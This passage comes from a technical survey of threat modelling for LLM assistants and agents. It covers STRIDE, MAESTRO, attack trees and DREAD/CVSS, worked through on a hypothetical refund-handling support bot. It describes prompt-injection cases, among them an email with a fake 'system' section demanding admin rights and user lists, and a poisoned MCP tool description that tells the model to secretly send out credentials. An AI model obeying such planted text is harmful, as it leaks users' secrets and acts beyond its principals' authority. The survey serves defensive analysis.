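3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, the quarantined model extracts it.
4. The interpreter attaches a label to every value, recording where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in code examines the labels and allows or denies the call.

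In the document example, a policy could block any attempt to send a private file to an address that came from an untrusted message, whether or not a model detects the attack.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of agent tasks with planted injections. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all of the injections. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that it was much more secure than defences that hide unneeded tools, mark untrusted text or repeat the user's request after that text. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) introduced FIDES, which, like CaMeL, labels data and checks the labels outside the model. FIDES also lost a modest amount of task success.

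CaMeL assumes that the person making the request is trusted, but the support assistant's requests are customers' emails, so the assistant would need some changes to use it. The developers would have to write the plan in advance, or have the privileged model write it from their instructions alone. The quarantined model could then read each email and return only an order number and a reason from a fixed list. Code would check the order and calculate the refund. A hostile email could still make the quarantined model choose the wrong reason, but the worst result would be a refund that the policy allows for a different reason.

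The design protects free text less well. If the quarantined model also writes the reply, an attacker could use text in an old ticket to make it give another customer false advice. The policy would not block this, because no tool call violates it. CaMeL's guarantees also depend on the quality of its policies, which someone has to write for each tool.

### Should the diagram show a boundary inside the window?

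Many practitioners still mark trust inside the context window. *A2AS* (2025) proposes a security framework in which code wraps every outside input in tags that show its origin and trust level. It calls these tags security boundaries, and ordinary software can also use them to log inputs or raise an alert. Microsoft recommends explicitly marking untrusted content, along with limited tool access and human approval. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) goes further by giving each input channel a fixed "integrity ring", so text in a lower ring can inform an answer but not overrule text in a higher one. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz have analysts tag such places as "Probabilistic Trust Boundaries".

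Brauchler objects to calling these measures boundaries. He expects attackers to get past every guardrail, and treats guardrails as an extra layer behind controls on what the model can reach. David C says current models "simply do not enforce a security boundary" inside a prompt, and warns teams about products that claim to stop injection. He also accepts that marking outside text makes attacks harder, so the two sides disagree more about how much protection a boundary on the diagram implies than about what to build.

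The critics have the stronger argument against drawing a trust boundary inside the context window. Readers of a data-flow diagram expect a dotted line to mean that something checks what crosses it, and nothing does so inside the context window. A team can instead list its tags and its model's training as mitigations, each with the failure rate from the team's own tests. It can then review the diagram again, assuming all of them have failed. If a customer's email could then trigger a refund without a return, the design still needs a check in the tool runner.

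## STRIDE applied to LLM applications, retrieval and agents

After drawing the data flows and trust boundaries, an analyst can apply the STRIDE-per-element rule to the support assistant. The four parts that matter most for refunds are prompt assembly, the call to the hosted model, the retrieval index, and the refund tool, the part of the tool runner that sends requests to the payment company. Prompt assembly, the model and the refund tool are processes, so each needs all six checks. The index is a data store but not a log, so it needs three. The table gives one threat for each of the 21 checks, though a real analysis would find several for some of them.

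| Element | Class | Threat | Boundary crossed | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt assembly | Spoofing | An email imitates the markers of a system message | Customer to retailer | Remove marker text; let code assign each text's role |
| Prompt assembly | Tampering | A very long email pushes the refund rules out of the prompt | Customer to retailer | Trim outside text, never the system prompt |
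| Prompt assembly | Repudiation | Staff can't show which text led to a refund | None | Log each context window with the source of every piece |
| Prompt assembly | Information disclosure | One customer's prompt includes another's notes | Between customers | Select notes by verified account |
| Prompt assembly | Denial of service | A flood of long emails delays other replies | Customer to retailer | Limit the length and number of emails per sender |
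| Prompt assembly | Elevation of privilege | A sentence in an email works as an instruction | Customer to retailer | Allow the output only what the sender may do |
| Model call | Spoofing | An impostor server poses as the vendor and collects prompts | Retailer to vendor | Verify the server's certificate |
| Model call | Tampering | A poisoned model version changes the replies | Vendor to retailer | Pin the version; rerun private tests before updating |
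| Model call | Repudiation | The vendor disputes what the model returned | Vendor to retailer | Store each output with the model version |
| Model call | Information disclosure | The vendor's copy of the prompts leaks | Retailer to vendor | Send only the details the reply needs |
| Model call | Denial of service | An email keeps the model looping until the budget runs out | Retailer to vendor | Cap the turns and cost per email |
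| Model call | Elevation of privilege | The model requests an action the customer may not take | Vendor to retailer | Check every call in the tool runner |
| Retrieval index | Tampering | A customer's ticket plants a false returns policy | Customer to retailer | Index only text that staff have approved |
| Retrieval index | Information disclosure | A search returns another customer's ticket | Between customers | Filter by account before searching |
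| Retrieval index | Denial of service | Hundreds of similar tickets crowd out the real policy | Customer to retailer | Search policies separately from tickets |
| Refund tool | Spoofing | Someone forges a customer's address to claim a refund | Customer to retailer | Verify the sender; pay only the original card |
| Refund tool | Tampering | The model supplies the wrong order or amount | Vendor to retailer | Calculate the amount from the order database |
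| Refund tool | Repudiation | A customer denies having received the refund | Retailer to payment company | Keep the payment company's confirmation |
| Refund tool | Information disclosure | Different refusals reveal which order numbers exist | Retailer to customer | Use the same wording for every refusal |
| Refund tool | Denial of service | Repeated requests use up the payment company's limit | Retailer to payment company | Limit refund attempts per account |
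| Refund tool | Elevation of privilege | The payment key works on every customer's order | Retailer to payment company | Check in code who placed the order |

Most of the refund tool's rows would be the same if the requests came from a web form, and ordinary code can handle those threats. The rule helps less when the attack is plain text. An analyst following it will check the index for tampering, but has to realise that a customer can tamper with it just by writing to support.

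### Poisoning a retrieval index

This attack has three steps. The attacker gets text into the index, the search selects that text for the question the attacker cares about, and the model relies on it. In the support assistant, the first step takes one email, because the index includes past tickets, which contain customers' emails. The second is not much harder, because a ticket that repeats a likely question, such as whether customers can return opened headphones, will probably match it. The third step succeeds easily if the prompt presents old tickets and official policies in the same way.

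The planted text can be an instruction or a false statement. Defences against prompt injection mostly target instructions, so they may miss a sentence claiming that customers can return opened headphones for a year. *Taking Maestro in Stride*, an article by the security consultancy Bishop Fox, describes a similar case with a travel-booking agent. Text in a vendor's files or the company's own leads the agent to treat a certain vendor as the company's preferred one, or a trip as already approved. The article recommends validating all data from external sources and making business-critical configuration files read-only.

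Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz measured the instruction variant on a system much like the support assistant, a chatbot running on Llama-3-8b that answered product questions and read customers' emails. Injections through retrieved documents succeeded 75% of the time. The rate fell to 10% after the researchers stripped markup from the retrieved text and wrapped it in tags. These figures are rough, since each category had only 10 prompts, run three times each, and 75% of 30 runs is not a whole number. They are also weak evidence about false statements, because an attack counted as successful if the chatbot left its intended scope, revealed its system prompt or produced prohibited content. Politely repeating a false returns policy would probably not have counted.

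### Threats that are hard to classify

One email in the same study starts as a complaint about an order, then has a section marked "system" that tells the chatbot to enter maintenance mode, make the customer an administrator and list all users. An analyst could classify this as spoofing because the sender poses as the developers, as tampering because the email corrupts the instructions the model reads, or as elevation of privilege because a customer gains an administrator's powers. Huang and colleagues classify prompt injection as tampering in their analysis of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), while Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz classify it as elevation of privilege.

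Hernan and colleagues' advice not to agonise over labels mostly holds, but in STRIDE-per-element the label affects where analysts look. Elevation of privilege checks apply only to processes, so that label won't lead an analyst to the retrieval index or the email's data flow. Tampering covers those elements too, although calling the injection tampering stretches the word. The label also affects which control comes to mind. "Spoofing" suggests checking who wrote the text, while "elevation of privilege" suggests limiting what the output can do, which still works when the model follows injected instructions. It seems best to record the injection once, with every element it can pass through and both controls.

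None of the six STRIDE classes covers a confidently wrong answer that no attacker caused. Suppose the assistant tells a customer that they have 90 days to return a coat when the policy says 30, and no planted text caused the mistake. Nobody posed as someone else, altered data or exceeded their permissions. The logs are complete, no secret leaked and the service was available, but the customer may still lose money. Huang and colleagues list "overreliance", meaning blind trust in a model's output, under tampering, but nobody tampered with anything here. The retailer could instead add a question to its analysis about how each part could fail without an attacker, as Mauri and Damiani did with failure modes.

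### Redefining the six classes

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz's STRIDE-AI redefines each STRIDE class for AI systems. The table's last column lists threats to the support assistant that an analyst could miss by reading the new definitions literally.

| Class | New meaning | Threat it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Model impersonation: a fake model service collects users' prompts | A forged customer address |
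| Tampering | Data or model poisoning that permanently changes behaviour | A wrong refund amount |
| Repudiation | Provenance loss: nobody can trace an output to its sources | A customer who denies receiving a refund |
| Information disclosure | Model inversion: queries recover training data | Another customer's ticket in a reply |
| Denial of service | Resource exhaustion through expensive queries | A real policy crowded out of the search results |
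| Elevation of privilege | Alignment bypass: prompts get past the model's safety training | A payment key that works on every order |

The new meanings are useful prompts for people who know ordinary STRIDE but have never heard of model inversion. If they replaced the original meanings, though, the threat model would miss much of what those cover, including the most likely way for the support assistant to leak data.

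Analysts apply the classes at each "probabilistic trust boundary" they have marked on the data flows. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz barely define this term and don't explain where to draw such a boundary or how to assign it a probability. The idea would be more useful if each boundary had a measured failure rate, such as the 10% for retrieved documents.

Their test used 50 attack prompts in five categories, and the attacks' overall success rate fell from 80% to 15% after the two mitigations. This suggests the mitigations helped one chatbot against prompts like these. The test doesn't show that the redefined classes help analysts find threats, because it had no comparison with ordinary STRIDE and didn't cover poisoning, impersonation or model inversion.

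In the email example, the model replied that it had made the customer an administrator and printed a list of users and passwords. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz treat this as a real breach, but the chatbot they describe has no tool for granting privileges. It also has no connection to a user database, so the model may have made up the list. A team that runs a similar test should check the system's state as well as the model's reply.

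### Dividing and dropping classes

Zhang and colleagues derived their checkpoints for the local agent OpenClaw from a diagram with three main trust boundaries: where user input enters the agent, where the agent hands work to its tools, and where it contacts outside services. At each one they asked three questions:

1. What data that an attacker controls crosses the boundary?
2. What privileged operation follows?
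3. Which component connects the two?

The answers led them to split tampering into two categories. In prompt-side tampering, untrusted text enters the model's instructions or memory. In execution-side tampering, untrusted data reaches a shell command, a file path or a plug-in that the agent loads. Different components handle the two, and an auditor looking for one would not find the other. For the support assistant, a false policy in a prompt belongs to the first category and a wrong amount in a refund request belongs to the second.

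They dropped repudiation, which they consider a matter of audit logs, and denial of service, which a source code audit mostly can't detect. This makes sense for a code scanner, but a retailer that did the same would lose 7 of the 21 checks in the support assistant's table, including those for disputed refunds and runaway costs.

Zhang and colleagues also settle ambiguous cases by going through the five checkpoints in a fixed order and letting the first one with a missing check determine the category. For example, if an attacker's text ends up in a log, the flaw counts as a network and communication problem, because the fix goes where the program writes the log. Applying this method to the hostile email would produce one entry for each missing check instead of one disputed label for the whole attack.

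Most of the 446 security advisories collected for OpenClaw describe familiar software flaws. The largest groups are authorization bypass (77), path traversal, in which an attacker reaches files outside the permitted folder (31), and command injection (30). Only 3 of the 44 main rules written for one scanner, and 4 of the 30 for the other, deal with prompts. Advisories about source code favour flaws that a programmer can fix, so they probably understate prompt injection. They still show that a full classical analysis of an agent's ordinary code is worthwhile.

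The researchers validated their scanner rules but not the categories behind them. The rules found many more of the known flaws than standard rules did, but the measure was generous. It counted a flaw as found if a rule flagged anything in a file that the fix later changed. On OpenClaw's current code, the two scanners raised 3,473 and 3,756 alarms. The researchers checked 25 from each, and only 3 in each sample were correct. They expect the categories to suit other local agents, but they tested only OpenClaw.

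### A seventh class, or seven layers

*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) keeps the original six classes and adds "A" for attacks specific to AI agents, such as prompt injection, poisoned context and unsafe tool use. This gives an analyst an obvious class for the hostile email. But each of the original classes corresponds to a security property, such as integrity, while "A" corresponds only to a type of system, so it doesn't tell the analyst what to protect. It also overlaps with tampering and elevation of privilege. The paper's evaluation is mostly about automating the analysis, and it doesn't report how many threats the method finds or misses.

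A larger change is MAESTRO, which organises threats by the layers of an agent system. Ken Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, introduced it on the site of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The seven layers are listed here with an example of each for the support assistant:

1. Foundation models: the vendor's model contains a backdoor.
2. Data operations: a ticket plants a false policy in the retrieval index.
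3. Agent frameworks: an attacker compromises a library that runs the agent's loop.
4. Deployment and infrastructure: someone steals the payment key from a server.
5. Evaluation and observability: the logs expose customers' emails.
6. Security and compliance, which cuts across the others: an attacker evades an AI tool that looks for refund fraud.
7. Agent ecosystem: an outside service's response makes the agent skip an approval.

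Ken Huang argues that STRIDE lacks the scope to deal with data poisoning and other attacks on machine learning, and doesn't explicitly consider how agents interact. The first criticism is overstated, because poisoning is tampering with a data store, which the classical rule already checks for. His second criticism is stronger for agents that collude or pursue the wrong goal, since these problems don't need an outside attacker and no STRIDE class describes them well.

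Bishop Fox suggests using both methods, but argues that STRIDE alone is enough for its simplest booking agent. Its reasoning is that the agent only passes data between employees and an internal database, so replacing it with an ordinary program wouldn't materially change the threats. That depends on who can write to the database, because vendors who can edit their own entries can plant instructions that an ordinary program would ignore.

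Its more capable agent also contacts airlines and approval systems, and analyzing it layer by layer reveals failures that STRIDE would miss. The agent might book flights to the wrong San Jose, or choose a date in the wrong year because the fare is lower. The suggested controls are firm limits, such as a maximum of $250 per flight, and requests for details when an instruction is ambiguous. Of all the methods, this comes closest to addressing confidently wrong answers.

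Threats can also be hard to assign to a single layer. Bishop Fox puts an agent with excessive access to approval data in layer 6 in one example and in layer 4 in the next. Prompt injection can enter through several layers. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (2025), which maps the parts of a web-browsing agent to MAESTRO, treats prompt injection as a threat across layers because these agents take in untrusted text at nearly every step.

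*Threat Modeling Google's A2A Protocol with the MAESTRO Framework* (Huang and Habler, 2025) also applies MAESTRO, to a protocol for communication between agents, and *Securing Agentic AI* (Zambare, Thanikella and Liu, 2025) applies it to a prototype agent that monitors networks. These case studies show that MAESTRO's layers can organise the threats to different designs. To test whether the layers reveal more threats than STRIDE, analysts would have to use both methods on the same system and compare the results with an independent list of threats. Bishop Fox uses both on one invented system but has no such list.

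The layers are also still changing. The Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2*, published for peer review in June 2026, has ten layers in three domains, with cross-cutting layers for governance, safety, monitoring and identity. Teams that sorted their threats into the original seven layers would have to sort them again.

### STRIDE and the Model Context Protocol

Huang and colleagues, who are a separate group from Ken Huang, applied the original six classes to MCP, the standard for connecting assistants to outside tools that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Their diagram has five components:

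- The host and client. The host is the application a person uses, such as Claude Desktop, and the client is the part of it that communicates with tool servers.
- The language model.
- The MCP server, which offers the tools.
- External data stores and services, such as files and databases.
- The authorization server, which issues access tokens.

The researchers list 57 threats, including 22 of tampering and 16 of information disclosure, but only one of repudiation (missing or weak logs). They took the threats from existing lists, including one by the security project OWASP, and used STRIDE only to sort them, so the small number for repudiation may reflect what those lists cover.

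They then rated each threat out of 50 with DREAD, the scheme that Mauri and Damiani used for the solar plant. Seven threats scored 40 or more:

| Threat | Score |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 50 |
| Command injection | 47.5 |
| Tool poisoning | 46.5 |
| Remote code execution | 45 |
| Access without authentication | 44 |
| Denial of service against a server | 42.5 |
| Confused deputy | 42 |

Only prompt injection and tool poisoning depend on a language model. The researchers acknowledge that the scores are subjective, and some overlapping threats received very different scores. For example, "tool poisoning" scored 46.5 in the data store component, while "advanced tool poisoning" scored 21.5 in the language model component.

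The study's main empirical evidence comes from tests in November 2025, when the researchers connected seven clients to a malicious server and tried four kinds of poisoned tool. One was presented as a tool for adding two numbers, but its description contained instructions for the model to first read a file of secret credentials, pass the contents along in an extra field and not mention this to the user. The others were designed to log the user's activity, create a phishing link, and download and run a script.

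| Client | Secret files | Activity log | Phishing link | Remote script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe |
| Cursor | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Cline | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Continue | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
| Gemini CLI | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Claude Code | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Langflow | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial |

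Of the 28 results, 16 were safe, 5 were unsafe and 7 were partial, meaning that the attack ran with warnings or limits. Huang and colleagues recommend Claude Desktop and Cline as the most secure clients. This is too favorable to Cline, which ran the remote script, while Continue, Gemini CLI and Claude Code had no unsafe results.

The researchers conclude that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model, but their tests don't separate the two. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in some clients, Gemini 2.5 Pro in Gemini CLI, Claude Opus 4 in Langflow and several models in Cursor. Many attacks failed only because the model refused to cooperate. The study also gives a single result for each combination, not a success rate over repeated runs, and the clients may have changed since the tests.

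If the retailer connected the support assistant to an outside tool server, it would need a new row in its STRIDE table for tampering with tool descriptions. Relying on the model to refuse would be risky, because the protection could disappear when the retailer switches models. The tool runner could instead reject any call with an unexpected field. If the retailer had approved only two numbers as input, this check would have blocked the extra field in the fake addition tool.

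## Attack trees, attack-defence trees and the rating of threats

The STRIDE table for the support assistant lists 21 threats separately. It doesn't show how an attacker could combine them or which ones the retailer should deal with first. Attack trees show the combinations, and scoring schemes such as DREAD and CVSS are meant to rank the threats.

### How an attack tree works

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) popularised the method with the example of a safe. The attacker's goal, opening the safe, is the root of the tree. The nodes below it are ways to reach the goal, such as cutting the safe open or learning the combination, and some of these have further steps. To learn the combination by eavesdropping, for example, the attacker has to listen to a conversation and get the owner to say the numbers.

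Leaves are the steps that the analyst doesn't break down further. Every other node is an OR node, which needs only one of its children to succeed, or an AND node, which needs all of them. The analyst gives each leaf a value and combines the values upwards to the root, using a rule that depends on what they measure.

| Value | OR node | AND node |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Possible if any child is possible | Possible only if all children are possible |
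| Minimum cost | The cheapest child's cost | The sum of the children's costs |
| Probability of success | 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ) | p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ |

Schneier gives the rules for feasibility and cost, and mentions probability as another possible value but gives no formula for it. The formulas in the table follow from probability theory if the steps are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't change the chances of another. All the children of an OR node fail with probability (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). The OR formula also assumes that the attacker tries every child. An attacker who can try only one would pick the one most likely to succeed, and the node would take that child's probability.

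Analysts can use an attack tree to find threats or to organise threats they have already found, as Adam Shostack explains in his textbook chapter *Attack Trees* (2014). ThreatFinderAI, a method designed for AI systems, produces attack graphs, which are closely related to attack trees.

### An unauthorised refund

Suppose an attacker wants a refund from the retailer without returning the item. The tool runner checks that the refund matches a real order and the amount paid, but it doesn't yet check whether the item came back. The tree below shows three routes to the goal. All the numbers are invented.

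| Node | Type | Chance of success | Attacker's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised refund | OR | 3.5% | $25 |
| 1. Hostile email | AND | 2% | $25 |
| 1.1 The email makes the model request a refund | Leaf | 4% | $5 |
| 1.2 The request matches a real order and amount | Leaf | 50% | $20 |
| 2. Planted policy | AND | 1% | $40 |
| 2.1 A false returns policy enters the ticket index | Leaf | 50% | $5 |
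| 2.2 Retrieval selects it for the attacker's next email | Leaf | 20% | $15 |
| 2.3 The model requests a refund that matches a real order | Leaf | 10% | $20 |
| 3. Stolen staff account | AND | 0.5% | $500 |
| 3.1 An employee gives away a password | Leaf | 5% | $200 |
| 3.2 The attacker gets past the second login check | Leaf | 10% | $300 |

The probability at the root is 1 − 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.995, or about 3.5%. The cost at the root is $25, because the hostile email is the cheapest route.

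A team can change a leaf and recalculate the tree. If better training halved the chance that an email makes the model request a refund, the probability at the root would fall to about 2.5%, and the cheapest attack would still cost $25. If the tool runner instead blocked refunds for items that had not been returned, the hostile email and the planted policy would both fail unless the attacker could also fake a return. If the attacker could not, only the stolen account would remain, with a probability of 0.5% and a cost of $500.

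The attacker's next-best option limits the value of any countermeasure. In one version of Schneier's safe example, the cheapest attack is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. Paying that person more might raise the price of the bribe to $80,000, but the cost of opening the safe would rise only to $60,000, because the attacker would threaten them instead.

The relevant routes also depend on the attacker. A customer who wants free headphones will probably try an email but would not steal an employee's password. A fraud gang might do both, across hundreds of orders.

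The 3.5% covers only the routes that someone thought of. Schneier recommends having someone else extend the tree, several times over some months if necessary, and updating the values as attacks get easier.

### Repeated attempts

The hostile email's 2% is the chance for a single email, but the attacker can keep sending them, as in the earlier example of 100 emails. For n independent attempts that each succeed with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. This is the OR rule with n identical children. For 50 emails it gives

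1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%

A threat model that records only the 2% chance of success per attempt is incomplete, because the overall risk also depends on the number of attempts. If the retailer limited each customer to five refund requests, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.98^5, or about 10%, although an attacker could get round the limit by opening more accounts.

Repetition also changes the cost. The $25 in the tree covers one attempt, but an attacker with a 2% chance of success needs 50 attempts on average to succeed once. If the same $20 order served for all of them and each email cost $5, a successful refund would cost about $270, so the attack would be profitable only for fairly expensive items. An attacker who automated the writing of the emails would pay much less.

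The 2% may be a weak estimate. If it came from one success in 50 test emails, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05% to 11% per email. The chance of at least one success in 50 attempts could then be anywhere from about 3% to more than 99%. A team needs hundreds or thousands of test attempts before this calculation can support a decision.

### Adding the defender's moves

Ordinary attack trees do not represent defences or the attacks devised to get round them. *Attack–Defense Trees* (Kordy, Mauw and colleagues, 2012) adds both, using attack nodes and defence nodes. Any node can have children of its own type, joined by AND or OR, and at most one child of the opposite type, which counters it. That countermeasure can also have steps and a countermeasure.

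Their main example, a data centre, includes a chain of this kind. Attackers try dictionary words as passwords, so the company requires strong passwords. People then write these on notes or reuse them on less secure sites, which gives attackers a new way in.

Suppose the retailer has an employee approve each refund that the assistant requests, and that the employee stops 90% of the fraudulent ones. For independent events, an attack with probability p and a countermeasure that works with probability q gives p(1 − q). The hostile email's success rate falls from 2% to 0.02 × 0.1, or 0.2%. Over 50 attempts the chance of at least one success is

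1 − 0.998^50 ≈ 9.5%

Multiplying the earlier 64% by 0.1 gives 6.4%, which is the attacker's chance of success if the retailer permanently blocks the attacker after the first request that an employee rejects. Without blocking, the chance is higher because 50 emails sometimes produce two or three fraudulent requests, and an employee might approve any of them. Blocking therefore reduces the risk by about a third, provided that the attacker can't return under another name.

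With the approval step, an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts to reach a given chance of success, so it now takes roughly 505 emails to still have a 64% chance.

The attacker may also counter the approval step, for example by attaching a fake photo of a damaged coat. If the employee believes the photo half the time, approval stops only 45% of fraudulent requests. The success rate per email rises to 1.1%, and the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts rises to about 42%.

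Approval applies to every refund the assistant requests, so its node belongs above both the hostile email and the planted policy. If the analyst attached it only to the hostile email, the planted policy would wrongly appear to be the easiest remaining route. The stolen staff account needs a separate countermeasure because the thief might be able to approve the refund.

Kordy and colleagues calculate the attacker's minimum cost in a similar way. They give every defence an infinite cost unless the tree contains an attack that counters it, since the attacker can't pay to remove it. In their example, an attack needs two steps costing 5 and 7, and a counterattack costing 6 defeats the defence, so the total is 18 instead of infinite. This rule treats a defence as perfect if the tree contains no counterattack, so it would miss the one fraudulent refund in ten that an employee approves by mistake.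 A team that rates probabilistic defences also needs the probability calculation.

Repeated steps can distort the totals. If the same tree lists the step that costs 5 twice, the total rises to 23, although the attack is logically the same. Whether to count a repeated step each time depends on the situation. Kordy and colleagues give the example of three doors that open with the same key. An attacker working out how long the attack takes should count each door, but one door is enough to show whether the attack is possible. In the refund tree, the hostile email and the planted policy both include the price of a real order, which an attacker who tries both might pay only once.

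The analyst therefore has to decide which question to answer before choosing a formula. *Quantitative Questions on Attack–Defense Trees* (Kordy, Mauw and Schweitzer, 2012) describes both the informal questions people ask about a scenario and the formal procedure for computing the answers.

### When the steps are not independent

The formulas treat 50 emails as independent attempts with the same chance of success. A real attacker reads the assistant's replies, drops the wording that failed and builds on whatever nearly worked. Suppose the success rate is 2% for the first 25 emails and 10% for the next 25. The chance of at least one success is then 1 − 0.98^25 × 0.9^25, or about 96%, compared with 64% if the rate stays at 2%. The adaptive tests described earlier relied on this kind of learning.

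Dependence between attempts can also work the other way. The 2% might mean that 2% of wordings almost always work and the rest almost never do. An attacker who sends the same email 50 times would then have about a 2% chance of success, while one who sends 50 different emails would have about a 64% chance. A team should therefore test many different wordings, because repeating a few only measures how reliably those few work.

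Dependence between defences is more dangerous, because the multiplication in AND nodes and countermeasures assumes independence. The approver's 90% may be an average over ordinary fraud. An email convincing enough to mislead the model may also mislead the employee, especially if the employee reads only the model's summary. In the worst case, the approver misses every request that results from such an email, and the rate stays at 2%. The risk is similar if a second language model is the approver, since the same text could influence both models. The calculation is more trustworthy if the approver works from different evidence, such as the warehouse's record of returned items.

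A single flaw can also enable attacks on several branches of a tree. Nagaraja and Bahsi note that indirect prompt injection and the poisoning of a knowledge base both depend on a system accepting outside text without checking it. If that condition holds, both attacks become more likely. An analyst can handle this by calculating the tree twice, once with the condition true and once with it false, and weighting the two results by how likely each case is.

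### From STRIDE to risk scores in a healthcare system

Nagaraja and Bahsi's healthcare study shows how a team might get from a long STRIDE list to a short list of risks. Users of their system type questions into a web application. An agent called the orchestrator plans the work, fetches patient records, calls outside services such as translators, and sends prompts to a language model. The system is a representative design that the researchers modelled. The analysis has four steps:

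1. Apply STRIDE-per-element to each component, and add attacks from MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and OWASP's list of LLM risks.
2. Choose the attacker's goals. The study has three: intervening in medical procedures, leaking health records and disrupting access to the system.
3. Draw a tree for each goal, with the conditions that each attack needs.
4. Pick out the specific harms in the tree and score each one for likelihood and impact.

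The published study works through only one goal, intervening in medical procedures. The main branches of its tree are prompt injection, badly managed sessions, orchestrator errors, tampering with the model, and interception of web traffic. Poisoning the model is an AND node because the attacker needs access to the training data, a system that retrains on it, and weak filtering. The tree therefore shows that a hospital can delete this path if it never retrains its model, whereas a STRIDE list would show poisoning as a single threat.

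Likelihood and impact each have a scale from 1 to 5, and the risk score is their product. Likelihood ranges from "rare" to "almost certain" and depends on how much medical knowledge and technical skill the attack needs. Impact ranges from no clinical harm to life-threatening harm or the failure of the whole system.

| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdiagnosis of a critical illness | 4 | 5 | 20 |
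| Corrupted medication advice | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Unauthorised procedures | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| One patient's data affecting another's care | 3 | 3 | 9 |

Prompt injection is the main reason for the two highest scores, because it needs neither medical knowledge nor special access. Nagaraja and Bahsi set each likelihood by the most plausible path to the harm, which amounts to taking the maximum at an OR node. This is sensible for an attacker who picks the best route. It also gives a harm with one path rated 4 the same score as a harm with five such paths.

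Fixing prompt injection alone might leave the misdiagnosis score at 20, because the study also gives a likelihood of 4 to an insider who exploits badly managed sessions. If the retailer rated refund threats this way, it would have to rescore the whole tree after each fix, as with the bribe in Schneier's safe example.

The weakest part is the handling of combined steps. For unauthorised procedures, an attacker typically needs both prompt injection, rated 4, and an error in the orchestrator, rated 2 to 3. Nagaraja and Bahsi balance these and arrive at 3. Multiplying the ratings would make no sense because they are ranks, not probabilities. But an attack that needs both steps can't be more likely than the harder one, so 3 is the highest defensible rating, and 2 is equally defensible. They plan to check their results with clinicians and security practitioners and to add countermeasures later.

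Scores of this kind can also hide how much risk remains after a fix. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, who use the same product of two five-point scales, rated prompt injection against their chatbot at 4 × 5 = 20, or "critical". After their mitigations cut the overall attack success rate from 80% to 15%, they lowered the rating to 2 × 5 = 10, or "medium". But an attacker with a 15% chance per attempt has about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, since 1 − 0.85^10 ≈ 80%. For a chatbot that reads email from anyone, the new rating looks too low. Their likelihood scale measures how much skill and tooling an attack requires, and their mitigations barely changed that.

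### DREAD and the problem of judgement

The scores in the solar plant and Model Context Protocol studies come from DREAD, a scheme named after five criteria: how much damage a threat would cause, how reliably an attacker could reproduce it, how easy it is to exploit, how many users it would affect, and how easily someone could discover it. Analysts typically score each criterion up to 10 and add or average the results.

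The answers depend heavily on how the analyst reads the questions. In the table, two invented analysts score the hostile refund email using the same facts.

| Question | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|
| Damage | 4: the retailer loses the price of one coat | 6: a gang would repeat the fraud |
| Reproducibility | 2: 49 emails out of 50 fail | 8: 50 emails will probably produce a success |
| Exploitability | 8: it takes an email and some practice | 10: anyone can write an email |
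| Affected users | 2: no customer loses anything | 4: honest customers will face stricter checks |
| Discoverability | 6: the attacker has to guess that a model reads the email | 10: injection is common knowledge |
| Total | 22 | 38 |

Neither analyst has made a mistake. Reproducibility is especially hard to rate for attacks on a language model, because the question is easier to interpret when an exploit either works or doesn't.

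Teams use the scores to rank threats, but the gaps between threats are often smaller than the disagreement between analysts. In the Model Context Protocol study, the seven highest-rated threats scored between 42 and 50. A difference of two points on each question would change a total by 10, enough to move the lowest of the seven above the highest. The study's half-point scores are more precise than the method justifies.

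Adding the scores also allows a minor threat to outrank a severe one. A threat that scores 1 for damage and 10 for everything else totals 41, while one that scores 10 for damage and 5 for everything else totals 30. A team that uses DREAD should at least record the reason for each score, as in the table, so that reviewers can debate the facts rather than the total.

### The same threat in different settings

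The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is more structured. Its base score in version 3.1 combines eight choices, such as whether the attack works over a network, whether the attacker needs an account and how badly confidentiality suffers, into a number up to 10. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review that draws on 198 works on attacks and defences, applied CVSS to four typical LLM systems: a model in development, a chatbot on the user's own device, an application that calls a model in the cloud, and an agent that assists a user.

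The threat "impersonating the user" scores 6.4 for the cloud application but 5.0 for the on-device chatbot. An attacker can reach the cloud service from anywhere, for example with a stolen session, but needs physical access or malware to misuse the on-device chatbot. Other threats score higher for the on-device chatbot, because someone who controls the device can study the model, query it without limits and try to extract its secrets. This is much harder if the model runs on a company's servers.

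A published score is therefore a poor substitute for the retailer's own diagram. If the support assistant's email intake doesn't verify sender addresses, an attacker can impersonate someone just by forging one. This attack differs from both of those in the review. CVSS rates both 6.4 and 5.0 as "medium", so the reasoning behind a score matters more than its label.

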